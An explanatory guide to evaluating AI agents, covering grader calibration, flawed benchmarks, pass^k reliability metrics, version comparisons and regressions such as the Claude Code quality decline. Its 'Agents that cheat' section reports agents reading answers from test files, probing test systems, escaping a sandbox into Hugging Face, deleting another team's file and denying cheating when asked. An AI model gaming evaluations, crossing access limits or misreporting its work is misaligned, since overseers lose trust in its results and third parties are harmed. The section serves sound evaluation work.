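Executable tests are the best choice wherever code can settle a question, such as whether an invoice exists or a total is correct, but they can reject good work that takes an unexpected form.

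Model graders can judge things that code cannot, such as whether a message to a supplier explains the charge clearly. Anthropic suggests using a separate grader for each criterion and letting it answer "Unknown" when it has too little information. Jarmak prefers pass or fail to a five-point scale when the result leads to a yes-or-no decision, because people and models use the middle of a scale inconsistently.

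Model graders can also favour an answer because of its position, its length or its resemblance to their own writing, as Zheng and colleagues found in a study Jarmak describes. A team can test for position bias by swapping the order of two answers, and for length bias by adding irrelevant detail to one of them. It can test for leniency by giving the grader two versions of the same work, one of which breaks a single rule.

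People are the slowest and most expensive graders, but their judgement is the standard for other graders, so it must first be consistent. Experts label the same results independently, discuss their disagreements, rewrite the criteria, and repeat the process with new results. If experts cannot apply the criteria consistently, a model grader that agrees with one of them may have learned only that person's habits.

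### Calibrating a model grader

Suppose an expert and a model grader judge the same 100 results from the billing agent:

| | Model passes it | Model fails it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert passes it | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Expert fails it | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 90 of the 100 results, which sounds good. But both of them pass 90% of the work, so they would agree often even if the model passed 90% of results at random. By chance, they would both pass a result 0.90 × 0.90 = 81% of the time and both fail it 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of the time, for an expected agreement of 82%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining possible agreement they achieve:

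κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A model that passed everything would also agree with this expert on 90 results, but its kappa would be zero because its expected agreement would be 90% too. If the expert also passed everything, kappa would be undefined because the formula would divide zero by zero.

No value of kappa is good enough for every purpose, partly because kappa depends on how common bad work is. In the example, the model grader catches half of the bad invoices and wrongly fails 5.6% of the good ones. If only 2% of the invoices were bad and these error rates stayed the same, kappa would be about 0.21. The team should therefore report both error rates alongside kappa, which also makes it clear that the grader misses half of the bad invoices despite 90% agreement.

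Jarmak describes two studies that suggest what careful calibration can achieve. Cemri and colleagues had six people refine their categories until kappa reached 0.88, and only then tested an automated annotator. Panthi and Abdelfattah had people label 115 disputed cases and compared five models with those labels. Kappa for the individual models ranged from 0.77 to 0.87, and they then used the models' majority vote on all 1,902 disputed cases.

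The grader's prompt and examples must not include the labelled cases or near-copies of them, or the grader may only be repeating answers it has seen. If the grader gives a score, the team should choose the pass mark on one set of labelled cases and measure the grader's error rates on another. The team has to repeat the calibration when the grader's model, the criteria or the kind of work changes.

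### Rare defects

Serious defects are usually rare, so a random sample contains too few of them to test a grader. In Jarmak's example, 1,000 results include 950 routine successes, 30 borderline cases and 20 clear defects. A random sample of 100 would contain two defects on average, and about 13% of such samples would contain none. If a sample contains two defects and the grader misses one, its measured detection rate falls from 100% to 50%.

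The remedy is to label many more of the rare cases than chance would supply. With 40 of each kind, the results might be:

| Kind of result | Per 1,000 real results | Labelled cases | Graded correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine success | 950 | 40 | 39 (97.5%) |
| Borderline | 30 | 40 | 30 (75%) |
| Clear defect | 20 | 40 | 24 (60%) |

The grader is right on 93 of the 120 labelled cases, or 77.5%. That understates its accuracy on real work, where routine successes are far more common. To estimate accuracy there, the team weights each rate by how common that kind of result is:

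0.95 × 97.5% + 0.03 × 75% + 0.02 × 60% ≈ 96.1%

But the overall figure doesn't show the errors that matter most. In 1,000 real results, this grader would miss 8 of the 20 clear defects and wrongly fail about 24 routine successes.

To find 40 defects, the team can search complaints and reversed invoices, or plant errors in good work. Defects from complaints are the ones that someone noticed, so the grader may do worse on subtler ones. The weights have to come from a random sample of real work.

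The same weighting applies to the suite's tasks. If half of them require the agent to refrain from acting but only 5% of real requests do, the unweighted score is a poor predictor of how often the agent will succeed.

### Wrong answer keys

An evaluation suite can contain errors. In the benchmark τ-bench, a model plays a customer and the agent handles the request under a company's rules. Of its 50 airline tasks, 24 contained errors. If every error made the benchmark reject the correct outcome, a perfect agent would score 52%, and an agent could score higher only by matching wrong answers.

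Errors in tasks and graders can mislead experienced teams. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing research results. One check had rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991, and some tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce exactly. Anthropic reports that the score rose to 95% after it fixed the faults and switched to a less restrictive harness, though it does not separate the two effects. METR found tasks in its time-horizon tests where the instructions were to reach a certain score but the grader required agents to exceed it, so agents that followed the instructions scored lower than agents that ignored them.

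Careful screening reduces such errors but does not eliminate them. Ninety-three professional developers screened SWE-bench Verified before its release. Jarmak recounts that OpenAI later audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, found flawed tests in 59.4% of those audited, and stopped reporting results on the benchmark in February 2026. OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro but withdrew the recommendation in July after estimating that about 30% of its tasks were broken.

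Reading traces is the best protection against unfair failures. If a failure is fair, the reader can see what the agent got wrong. The reader may also see that the agent found a better solution than the designers had in mind. In a later version of τ-bench, Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that helped the customer. Anthropic considers this the better answer, but an airline might disagree.

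### Leaked answers and weak tests

An agent can pass without solving the problem if it has already seen the answer. OpenAI's audit found that leading models could reproduce details of some SWE-bench Verified solutions from the task identifiers alone. The task itself can also contain the answer. Jarmak reports that Aleithan and colleagues reviewed one agent's successes on the original SWE-bench and found the solution in the issue or its comments in 32.67% of them. Another 31.08% of the successes had passed tests that were too weak. Excluding both groups lowered the agent's success rate from 12.47% to 3.97%.

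One way to estimate the effect of leaks is to write private tasks that match the public ones in difficulty:

gap = score on public tasks − score on matched private tasks

Some models scored up to 8 points lower on a private version of a public set of school arithmetic problems than on the public set, while many leading models showed little difference. Because the gap varies, a team cannot use one model's gap to correct another's score. Tasks published after a model's training ended are also less likely to have been in its training data. A company's private suite starts with the same advantage but gradually loses it, because each change that developers keep for raising the score fits the agent more closely to those tasks. The team should therefore set some tasks aside and use them rarely.

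A team can strengthen weak tests by writing plausible wrong answers and adding tests until the suite rejects them. When Yu and colleagues did this for a coding benchmark, 19.71% of the solutions that had passed now failed, and the top score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%. Jarmak used a check that takes less work, running an agent that only repeated its instructions. The agent got credit from some graders, and full marks from one that searched for words already in the prompt. In the billing suite, an agent that does nothing should fail every task that requires an invoice. It will pass some of the tasks where holding back is right, so the team should report scores for the two groups separately.

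### Agents that cheat

A capable agent may find a way to satisfy the grader without doing the task. Jarmak scored agents on how much of the relevant code they found, but withdrew the measure a day later because an agent could have earned a perfect score by returning the entire repository.

Cheating can account for a large share of a benchmark's passes. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 security tasks in which the agent had to find a hidden piece of text. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but only 26.1% after excluding passes that involved cheating. Models cheated by searching the internet for published solutions and reading the answers from files in the test system. A strict instruction that listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But instructions increased cheating in four models, and the remaining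 cheating shifted from web searches to probing the test system. Removing access to the answers is therefore safer than forbidding their use.

Agents can also look for answers outside the test environment. According to the Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026), a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. Asking an agent whether it cheated is a poor safeguard. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that all five models it tested cheated on security tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked.

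Cheating rates differ widely between models. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of the 20 models, at 0.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs, and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The highest rates were 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

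*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test of cheating that covers 11 environments and runs each variant of a scenario five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary to reach the goal. In one run, an agent that had to free space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private, which stops developers from training on them but makes it hard for outsiders to judge how closely the scenarios resemble other work. A team that switches models should read the new model's traces before comparing scores, because the new model may reach the same pass rate with far more cheating.

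### Epoch's evaluation on its own work

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, built a suite from tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. It judged the results by the standards it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

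*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. A manager relying on the index would have had no reason to prefer either model for this work. The 82% average could also mislead, because no result from Fable fully met the standard.

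Hong and colleagues give three reasons why benchmark scores can overstate a model's usefulness. Benchmarks often compare new models with older ones instead of with people, they tend to test work that is easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models to do well on them. Many benchmarks also supply the context an agent needs, whereas Epoch's tasks require the agent to gather it.

The evaluation covers only Epoch's work, so a company with simpler tasks may get much better results. Even at Epoch, two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, so using them as graders would probably have produced higher scores.

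## Measuring reliability from repeated runs

A team must run each task in an evaluation suite more than once to see whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time or on different ones. Repeated runs also help the team judge whether a new version is better or only scored higher by chance.

### Pass@k and pass^k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs at a task succeeds. Pass^k is the chance that all k runs succeed. If each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others,

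pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, pass@8 is 1 − 0.1^8, or almost exactly 100%, while pass^8 is 0.9^8, or 43%.

Both figures also depend on where the failures fall. Two suites with the same average can give very different results:

| | Every task succeeds nine times in ten | Nine tasks in ten always succeed, the tenth never does |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 90% | 90% |
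| Pass@8 | nearly 100% | 90% |
| Pass^8 | 43% | 90% |

Pass@k suits work where failed attempts do little harm and a dependable check can pick out a good result, such as writing a function that already has thorough tests. Pass^k suits a job that the agent repeats and that takes effect each time, such as sending the same kind of invoice every month. If the agent does a job only once, the average success rate is the figure to use.

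Neither measure gives the chance that an agent handles eight different requests correctly. If the requests are drawn at random, that chance is 43% for both suites, because one request in ten always fails in the second. The second suite is still better for an operator, who can find out which requests fail and send them to a person.

Real results lie between these extremes. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) ran each model eight times on every task. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 69% of runs. Its pass^8 was 44%, but would have been about 5% if all the tasks had been equally hard for it. Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had almost the same average success rate, at 29% and 28%, but Gemini solved 18% of the tasks in all eight runs, while Kimi solved none every time.

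The gap is also large on other kinds of work. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) runs each of the 507 business tasks in its Thinkingbox benchmark 20 times. Kimi K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once, but only 17.6% in all 20 runs (pass^20). On the coding tasks in *SWE Atlas* (2026), scores fell to between a half and a third when all three runs had to succeed instead of at least one.

### Estimating them from a few runs

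Nobody knows an agent's true success rate on a task, so a team has to estimate pass@k and pass^k from the runs it has. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, set out the standard estimates for a task that succeeded in c of n runs:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The second formula gives the share of all possible groups of k recorded runs in which every run succeeded. If a task succeeded in 9 of 10 runs, 9 of the 45 possible groups of eight leave out the failed run, so the estimate of pass^8 is 20%.

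That looks low for an agent that may well succeed 90% of the time, but such an agent will also sometimes succeed in all ten runs, which gives an estimate of 100%. Over many evaluations, the estimates average to the correct 43%. Raising the observed success rate to the eighth power is simpler, but would give an average of 55%.

Thinkingbox uses the simpler method, which gives GPT-5.2 a pass^20 of 11.75%, although the model succeeded in all 20 runs on only 44 of the 507 tasks, or 8.7%.

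The team should calculate pass^k for each task and then average the results. For the second suite in the table above, this gives the correct figure of 90%, whereas applying the formula to the suite's average success rate would give 43%.

### Twelve metrics

Pass^k only counts successes. Rabanser and colleagues also wanted to measure how an agent behaves when conditions change, whether its stated confidence is useful and how much harm its failures do. They defined twelve metrics for their four dimensions and scored each metric from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

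**Consistency** has four metrics. Outcome consistency for a single task is

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeeded, and the score for a suite is the average over its tasks. A task that the agent solved in 4 of 5 runs scores (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36. Five successes score 1, and so do five failures, because the metric rewards repeatable results whether or not they are right.

A score based on five runs tends to be slightly too high. An agent whose result on each run is a coin toss should score 0, but it would average 0.2, because five results cannot split evenly and are sometimes all the same. Scores based on different numbers of runs are therefore not directly comparable.

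Two other metrics compare the agent's steps between runs, one by the mix of action types, such as searches and edits, and the other by their order. The fourth, resource consistency, measures how much the use of resources such as money, time and tool calls varies between runs. It divides the standard deviation of each resource's use by its mean, averages these ratios and takes e to the power of minus the result. If the standard deviation is on average half the mean, the score is e^(−0.5), or about 0.61.

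**Robustness** has three metrics, each a ratio:

robustness = accuracy under changed conditions / accuracy under normal conditions

The score is an agent's success rate under changed conditions divided by its normal success rate, capped at 1. The changes are tool faults, different data formats and reworded instructions. An agent that solves 80% of tasks normally and 72% after rewording scores 0.90.

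**Predictability** compares the agent's stated confidence with its results. To measure calibration, Rabanser and colleagues group tasks by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, and subtract the weighted average gap from 1. Discrimination is the share of success-failure pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success. The Brier score combines the two:

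Brier score = 1 − average of (c − y)²

where c is the stated confidence, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Suppose three agents each solve 7 of 10 tasks:

| Stated confidence | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 0.80 | None | 0.75 |
| 70% on every task | 1.00 | None | 0.79 |
| 95% on the seven successes, 30% on the three failures | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

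The second agent is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which results to check. The third agent's confidence is much more useful for that, even though it is less accurate on average.

**Bounded harm**, which Rabanser and colleagues call safety, combines two metrics, the frequency and the severity of rule violations:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

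Severity is 0.25, 0.5 or 1, depending on the worst violation in the task. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits the most serious kind in 1% of tasks.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because averaging it with the rest would hide rare catastrophes, and they advise treating it as a hard constraint. The safety score can also hide rare catastrophes, as the two agents that score 0.99 show, so an operator should look at frequency and severity separately. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) reports every metric separately and recommends setting the minimum acceptable results before the runs, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the outcome.

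### The study of 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. The first, GAIA, has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning. The second was the airline part of τ-bench, reduced to the 26 tasks without known errors.

Each agent attempted every task five times under normal conditions. The researchers then gave it five rewordings of each task that imitated hurried users, with typos and abbreviations. In other runs, they renamed data fields and changed date formats, or injected faults such as timeouts and server errors into 20% of calls. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the record of the run for violations.

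Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability rose only slightly. The reliability gain was moderate on τ-bench and close to zero on GAIA.

Outcome consistency was low for all the models. On GAIA, the six agents with the highest overall consistency had outcome scores of only 0.64 to 0.72, according to Princeton University researchers. Four of the six solved 35% of the tasks or fewer, which means much of their consistency came from failing the same tasks on every run. Agents also chose similar types of action from run to run but took them in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models can approach a task in more ways.

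Most models lost little accuracy when tools failed or data formats changed. The result for tool faults is weaker than it looks. The paper's code for injecting faults retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success, before returning an error to the agent. If the experiments used this code, faults reached the agents in only about 2% of calls.

Rewording the task hurt performance more, and the size of the drop varied widely between models. The drop was larger on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of the question can lead to a completely different web search. On τ-bench, the agent has few valid actions to choose from, so a misreading does less damage.

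Recent models were much better calibrated, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but stagnated or got worse on GAIA. A recent model can therefore estimate its success rate on GAIA without being any better than older models at identifying which questions it got wrong.

Recent models also broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations on τ-bench. Serious violations were rare, but a company that lets an agent issue refunds would still have to prevent them.

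### How large the gain was

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the detailed scores. Two of its pages, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, allow a comparison of models released about four months apart:

| Metric | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.87 | 1.00 |
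| Calibration | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Brier score | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Share of tasks without a violation | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Overall reliability | 0.81 | 0.89 |

On τ-bench, reliability improved almost as fast as accuracy between these two models. The rise in reliability from 0.81 to 0.89 removed about 42% of the distance to a perfect score, and the 19-point gain in accuracy removed about 48%. Reliability scores fall in a narrow range near the top of the scale, partly because nearly every model does well on tool faults, so a given improvement looks smaller. The GAIA results support the researchers' conclusion better, since GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable there than their predecessors.

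Part of the gain on τ-bench also comes from accuracy. The Brier score depends on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues designed the metrics to be independent of it. An agent that always says it is 90% confident would score 0.67 at 60% accuracy and 0.83 at 80%, an increase close to the actual one. GPT-5.5's better discrimination is stronger evidence that predictability improved. With only 26 tasks, small differences such as the one in violations mean little.

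The tracker also describes corrections to the study. An earlier formula for outcome consistency mistakenly gave zero to any task with mixed results, which four readers noticed independently. On GAIA, agents could find the answers in a task file or on public websites, so the researchers removed the answers from the file and blocked common sites that host them. The figures here come from the corrected version.

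### Objections and replies

Rabanser and colleagues argue in an appendix that reliability needs to be measured separately from capability unless an agent never fails. This answers the objection that matters most for a builder, which is that reliability may follow from capability. If an agent does fail, it matters whether it fails on the same tasks each time, because an operator can debug those failures or keep those tasks away from the agent. They also expect benchmarks to become harder as models improve, so that perfect scores remain rare.

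A related objection is that some of these qualities are not always desirable. A tool for generating ideas should give different answers each time, and an agent that varies its approach may get around an unexpected obstacle. One reply is that users can reweight the metrics or leave some out. That is reasonable, but it makes a single overall score of little use for comparing agents that do different jobs.

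They concede several limits. They used only one harness per benchmark, and studies that vary the harness have found that some models do far worse in one than in another. They plan to test Claude Code and Codex. GPT-4o's safety judgements could be wrong, and they leave checking them against human judgements to future work. They also set the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's output, to zero where they could, so agents may be less consistent at ordinary settings.

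The metrics do not measure reliability in the classical engineering sense, which is the chance that a system works without failure for a set time under set conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that nobody can yet define failure, the mix of requests or the operating conditions for agents in general. An operator with one agent and one job often can define them. For example, a company that runs a billing agent can define a wrong invoice and knows roughly which requests arrive each month.

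*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds two dimensions, recoverability and governability, for systems that act on the outside world or keep memory. None of the twelve metrics measures whether an agent resumes correctly after a crash or stops when someone tells it to.

### Newer models

In late November 2026, the tracker still covered the same 15 models. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) applied four of the metrics to Codex agents on CORE-Bench, but the newest model in that comparison was GPT-5.4. For later models, the best evidence comes from benchmarks that report pass^k.

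Thinkingbox suggests that consistency can improve faster than accuracy. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra, the average success rate rose from 46.3% to 58.3%, while pass^20 rose from 11.8% to 46.9%. Astra ranked fifth by average success but second by pass^20, just behind Claude Opus 5 at 47.5%. On FinancialAuditBench, however, Astra was less consistent than the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Both succeeded in 44% of runs, but Astra's pass^8 was 13% and Sol's was 18%.

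The claim that reliability lags behind accuracy does not hold for every new model or kind of work. But even the best model on Thinkingbox succeeds in every run on fewer than half the tasks. Operators also cannot infer consistency on one job from results on another.

Training may explain some of the improvement. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B on Thinkingbox before and after reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful runs. Average success rose by 4 to 15 points in each of five business areas, while pass@20 hardly changed. This fits with the model learning to succeed more often at tasks it could already solve occasionally, without learning to solve many new ones.

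### Comparing two versions

Suppose a team rewrites its billing agent's instructions and runs the old and new versions once each on the same 100 tasks. The old version passes 80 and the new one passes 88.

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 76 | 4 |
| Old version fails | 12 | 8 |

The 84 tasks with the same result do not favour either version. If the versions were equally good, each of the other 16 tasks would be as likely to be a gain as a loss. McNemar's exact test, which Liu and Han use to compare harnesses, gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4:

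p = 2 × [C(16,12) + C(16,13) + C(16,14) + C(16,15) + C(16,16)] / 2^16 = 2 × 2,517 / 65,536 ≈ 0.08

If the versions were equally good, a split like this would occur about 8% of the time. The split is therefore weak evidence for the new instructions, and a good reason to run more tasks before deciding.

Comparing the results task by task is more precise because it removes the effect of some tasks being harder than others. Here, the standard error of the 8-point gain is 3.9 points with matching, but it would be 5.2 points if the team treated the results as two unrelated samples.

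Many results change between runs even when nobody touches the agent, so the number of changed results alone does not show that a change to the agent had an effect. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 50 tasks under identical conditions. The share of tasks whose scores varied ranged from 18% for one of OpenAI's Sol models to 46% for one of Anthropic's Sonnet models. Gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so the instability was not visible in the average score.

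Average scores also vary between runs. Liu and Han cite a study by Bjarnason and colleagues in which scores from ten runs of one unchanged setup on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points. That benchmark has 500 tasks, and scores on a suite of 100 would probably vary more. The team can run the old version twice to see how much its own scores vary by chance.

If the team has several runs of each task, it should calculate each version's success rate on every task, then subtract one version's rate from the other's. A paired t-test on these differences, or a bootstrap that repeatedly resamples the tasks, gives the uncertainty in the average difference. The team should not count five runs of 100 tasks as 500 separate tasks, because repeated runs of one task share its difficulty.

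Milletarì and Kundu show how misleading that mistake can be. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the correct standard error of the average success rate was 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gave 2.5 points, about a third of the correct figure. They split the variance of the average into two parts:

variance = v/M + q/(N × M)

where M is the number of tasks, N is the number of runs per task, v is the variance of the true success rates between tasks, and q is the average variance between runs of the same task. More runs per task reduce only the second part, while more tasks reduce both.

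If true success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, as in their simulation, v is 1/12 and q is 1/6. The expected standard error is then 6.8 points for 20 tasks run 20 times each, and 2.5 points if the same 400 runs are spread over 400 tasks. Adding tasks is therefore the better way to estimate the average success rate on future work, but a team has to repeat tasks to find out which ones the agent handles consistently.

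Detecting small improvements requires a large task suite. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on 445 tasks has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of about 5 points. A team with 50 tasks will miss many improvements of that size, so a result of "no significant difference" on a small suite does not show that two versions are equally good.

An improved average can also hide losses on individual tasks. In the banking part of Thinkingbox, reinforcement learning raised Qwen's average success from 47.9% to 62.4%, but its observed success rate fell on 28 of the 104 tasks. Some of those losses are probably noise, but the billing team should still rerun its 4 lost tasks and read the traces, because in one of them the agent might now be sending an invoice without approval.

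### Bounding rare failures

A run of successes can seem to prove more than it does. Suppose the billing agent completes 300 independent runs without sending an invoice to the wrong company. If its true failure rate were 1%, it would still have about a 5% chance of getting through all 300:

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

So 300 clean runs rule out rates much above 1% at the usual 95% confidence level, but a rate just below 1% remains possible. For n clean runs, the upper bound is

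1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Independent runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A business that sends 200 invoices a day could therefore still send up to two a day to the wrong company, even after 300 test runs without an error.

The runs also have to be independent and representative of real work. If the 300 runs are 30 tasks repeated ten times, and each task either always triggers the failure or never does, the repeats add no information and the upper bound is 9.5%. If the grader catches only 60% of wrong invoices, the upper bound after 300 clean, independent runs is about 1.7%.

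Testing becomes impractical when a single failure would be unacceptable. Rabanser and colleagues cite aviation's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the same formula, demonstrating that rate would take about three billion hours of testing without an accident. For such failures, an operator should rely on limits that make them impossible, such as a billing tool that looks up the recipient itself, and use tests to confirm that the limits work.

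## Changing, monitoring and repairing a running system

Test results describe the system the team tested, but a system in use keeps changing. The team edits a prompt, an engineer updates a tool, or the vendor replaces a model. Any of these changes can make an agent worse at work it used to do well.

### One version for the whole configuration

The team should store the model and its settings, the prompts, the tools, the context rules and the permissions under one version number, and record that number for every run. Anyone who finds a bad result can then see which combination produced it. Versioning the model alone is not enough, because the same model can do better or worse in a different harness.

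The version also has to cover settings that people don't usually think of as part of the agent, such as the default reasoning effort or what happens to a session that has been idle for an hour. Both contributed to the best-documented case of an agent getting worse.

### How Claude Code got worse

In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code had deteriorated. Fortune (2026) reports that some cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at AMD called it "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product around the model:

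| In force | Change | Purpose | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | Shorter waits | Users found the agent less intelligent |
| 26 March to 10 April | Old reasoning cleared when a user resumed a session after an hour | Cheaper, faster resumption | A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the agent forgot why it had acted |
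| 16 to 20 April | Instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final replies to 100 | Less wordy output | Coding quality fell |

Existing evaluations failed in a different way for each change. For the first, they had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits, but the company misjudged how much users would mind the drop in intelligence.

The second change passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. Finding the cause took more than a week.

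The third change showed no sign of harm in several weeks of testing. Engineers later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. Liu and Han's estimate, scaled up, implies that a team would need about 1,200 tasks to have a good chance of detecting a drop that small.

The three changes also affected different users at different times, so together they looked like random variation. Anthropic now plans to test every prompt change on each model, release risky changes gradually, and have more staff use the public version.

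Changes in an agent's behaviour can reveal a decline that does not show up in its scores. InfoQ (2026) describes Stella Laurenzo's independent audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files, which found that the agent had shifted from researching first to editing first. Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in the audit, but a team can track the same pattern in its own traces.

An agent can also get worse when the operator has changed nothing. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults on the company's servers in August and September 2025. One fault sent 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for longer contexts. A routine change in load balancing later raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server, and their next messages tended to go there too. Evaluations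 missed the problem partly because they were noisy and Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could inspect.

An operator cannot inspect the vendor's servers, but can rerun a fixed set of tasks every day with an unchanged configuration. A lasting drop in performance then suggests that the cause is the vendor or a connected service. The set should include difficult situations that occur in real work. For the billing agent, one task should wait overnight for approval and then resume.

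### Tuning that does not survive a new model

A planned change of model can also undo earlier improvements. Amazon Science's *Bridging intent and execution in agentic systems* observes that changes that improve results with one model often help less, stop helping or do harm with newer ones, because they depend on behavior that the next model may not share. For example, a target of 50 or more tool calls got Claude models to check their environment instead of reasoning at length, but Gemini and Grok models took the target literally and made empty calls to reach it.

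*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind that article, tested a harness that is mostly the same for every model, with small adjustments for each family. The harness matched or beat the published score in 61 of 66 model-benchmark combinations. This result supports a shared core, but the test did not measure how much performance a heavily tuned harness loses when the model changes.

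Three other studies moved tuned harnesses directly from one model to another: *Reinforcement Building* (2026) on software security, *VERSE* (2026) on coding and *AutoSaddler* (2026) on general assistant tasks.

| Study | Harness tuned for | Model that then used it | Change in success rate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Reinforcement Building* | Muse-Glimmer-30B | GPT-OSS-120B | −12.2 |
| *Reinforcement Building* | Gemma-4-31B | Nemotron-3.5 | −3.0 |
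| *Reinforcement Building* | Muse-Glimmer-30B | Gemma-4-31B | +24.5 |
| *VERSE* | One model (ten harnesses) | A different model | About 0 on average |
| *AutoSaddler* | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | +5.6 |

A weaker model that lacked the general repair procedures in the harness gained the most, and a harness built for that model raised its score even more, by 32.2 points. *VERSE* suggests that fixes for mistakes many models make, such as bad quoting in shell commands, carry over, while corrections for one model's habits do not. This explanation is plausible but comes from comparing a few harnesses.

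Some gains from tuning are doubtful even on the original model. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) examined 21 cases in which automatic tuning had clearly raised scores. Much of the gain came from overfitting to the tuning tasks or from using more computation, and the gain often did not carry over to other tasks. A team should therefore test its tuned system on tasks it did not tune on, and compare it with the untuned version given the same amount of computation.

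### The order of an upgrade

An upgrade can separate the effect of the new model from the effect of everything else if the team works in this order:

1. Run the old configuration on the new model and change nothing else.
2. Compare the two models task by task, with repeated runs, and read the traces wherever results differ.
3. Remove or adjust one part of the harness at a time, and rerun the suite after each change.
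4. Release the result to a small share of real work.
5. Keep the old configuration ready until the new one has handled a full range of work.

A poor result in the first step does not prove that the new model is worse, because the cause may be tuning left over from the old one. GPT models, for instance, edit code best with a particular patch format, and Grok-4.20 did better when the harness stopped showing line numbers. The team should check for such mismatches before rejecting the model. The third step follows the method that worked for Anthropic's engineer after changing everything at once had failed. Corrections for one model's habits should apply only to that model, so that they do not affect the next one unnoticed.

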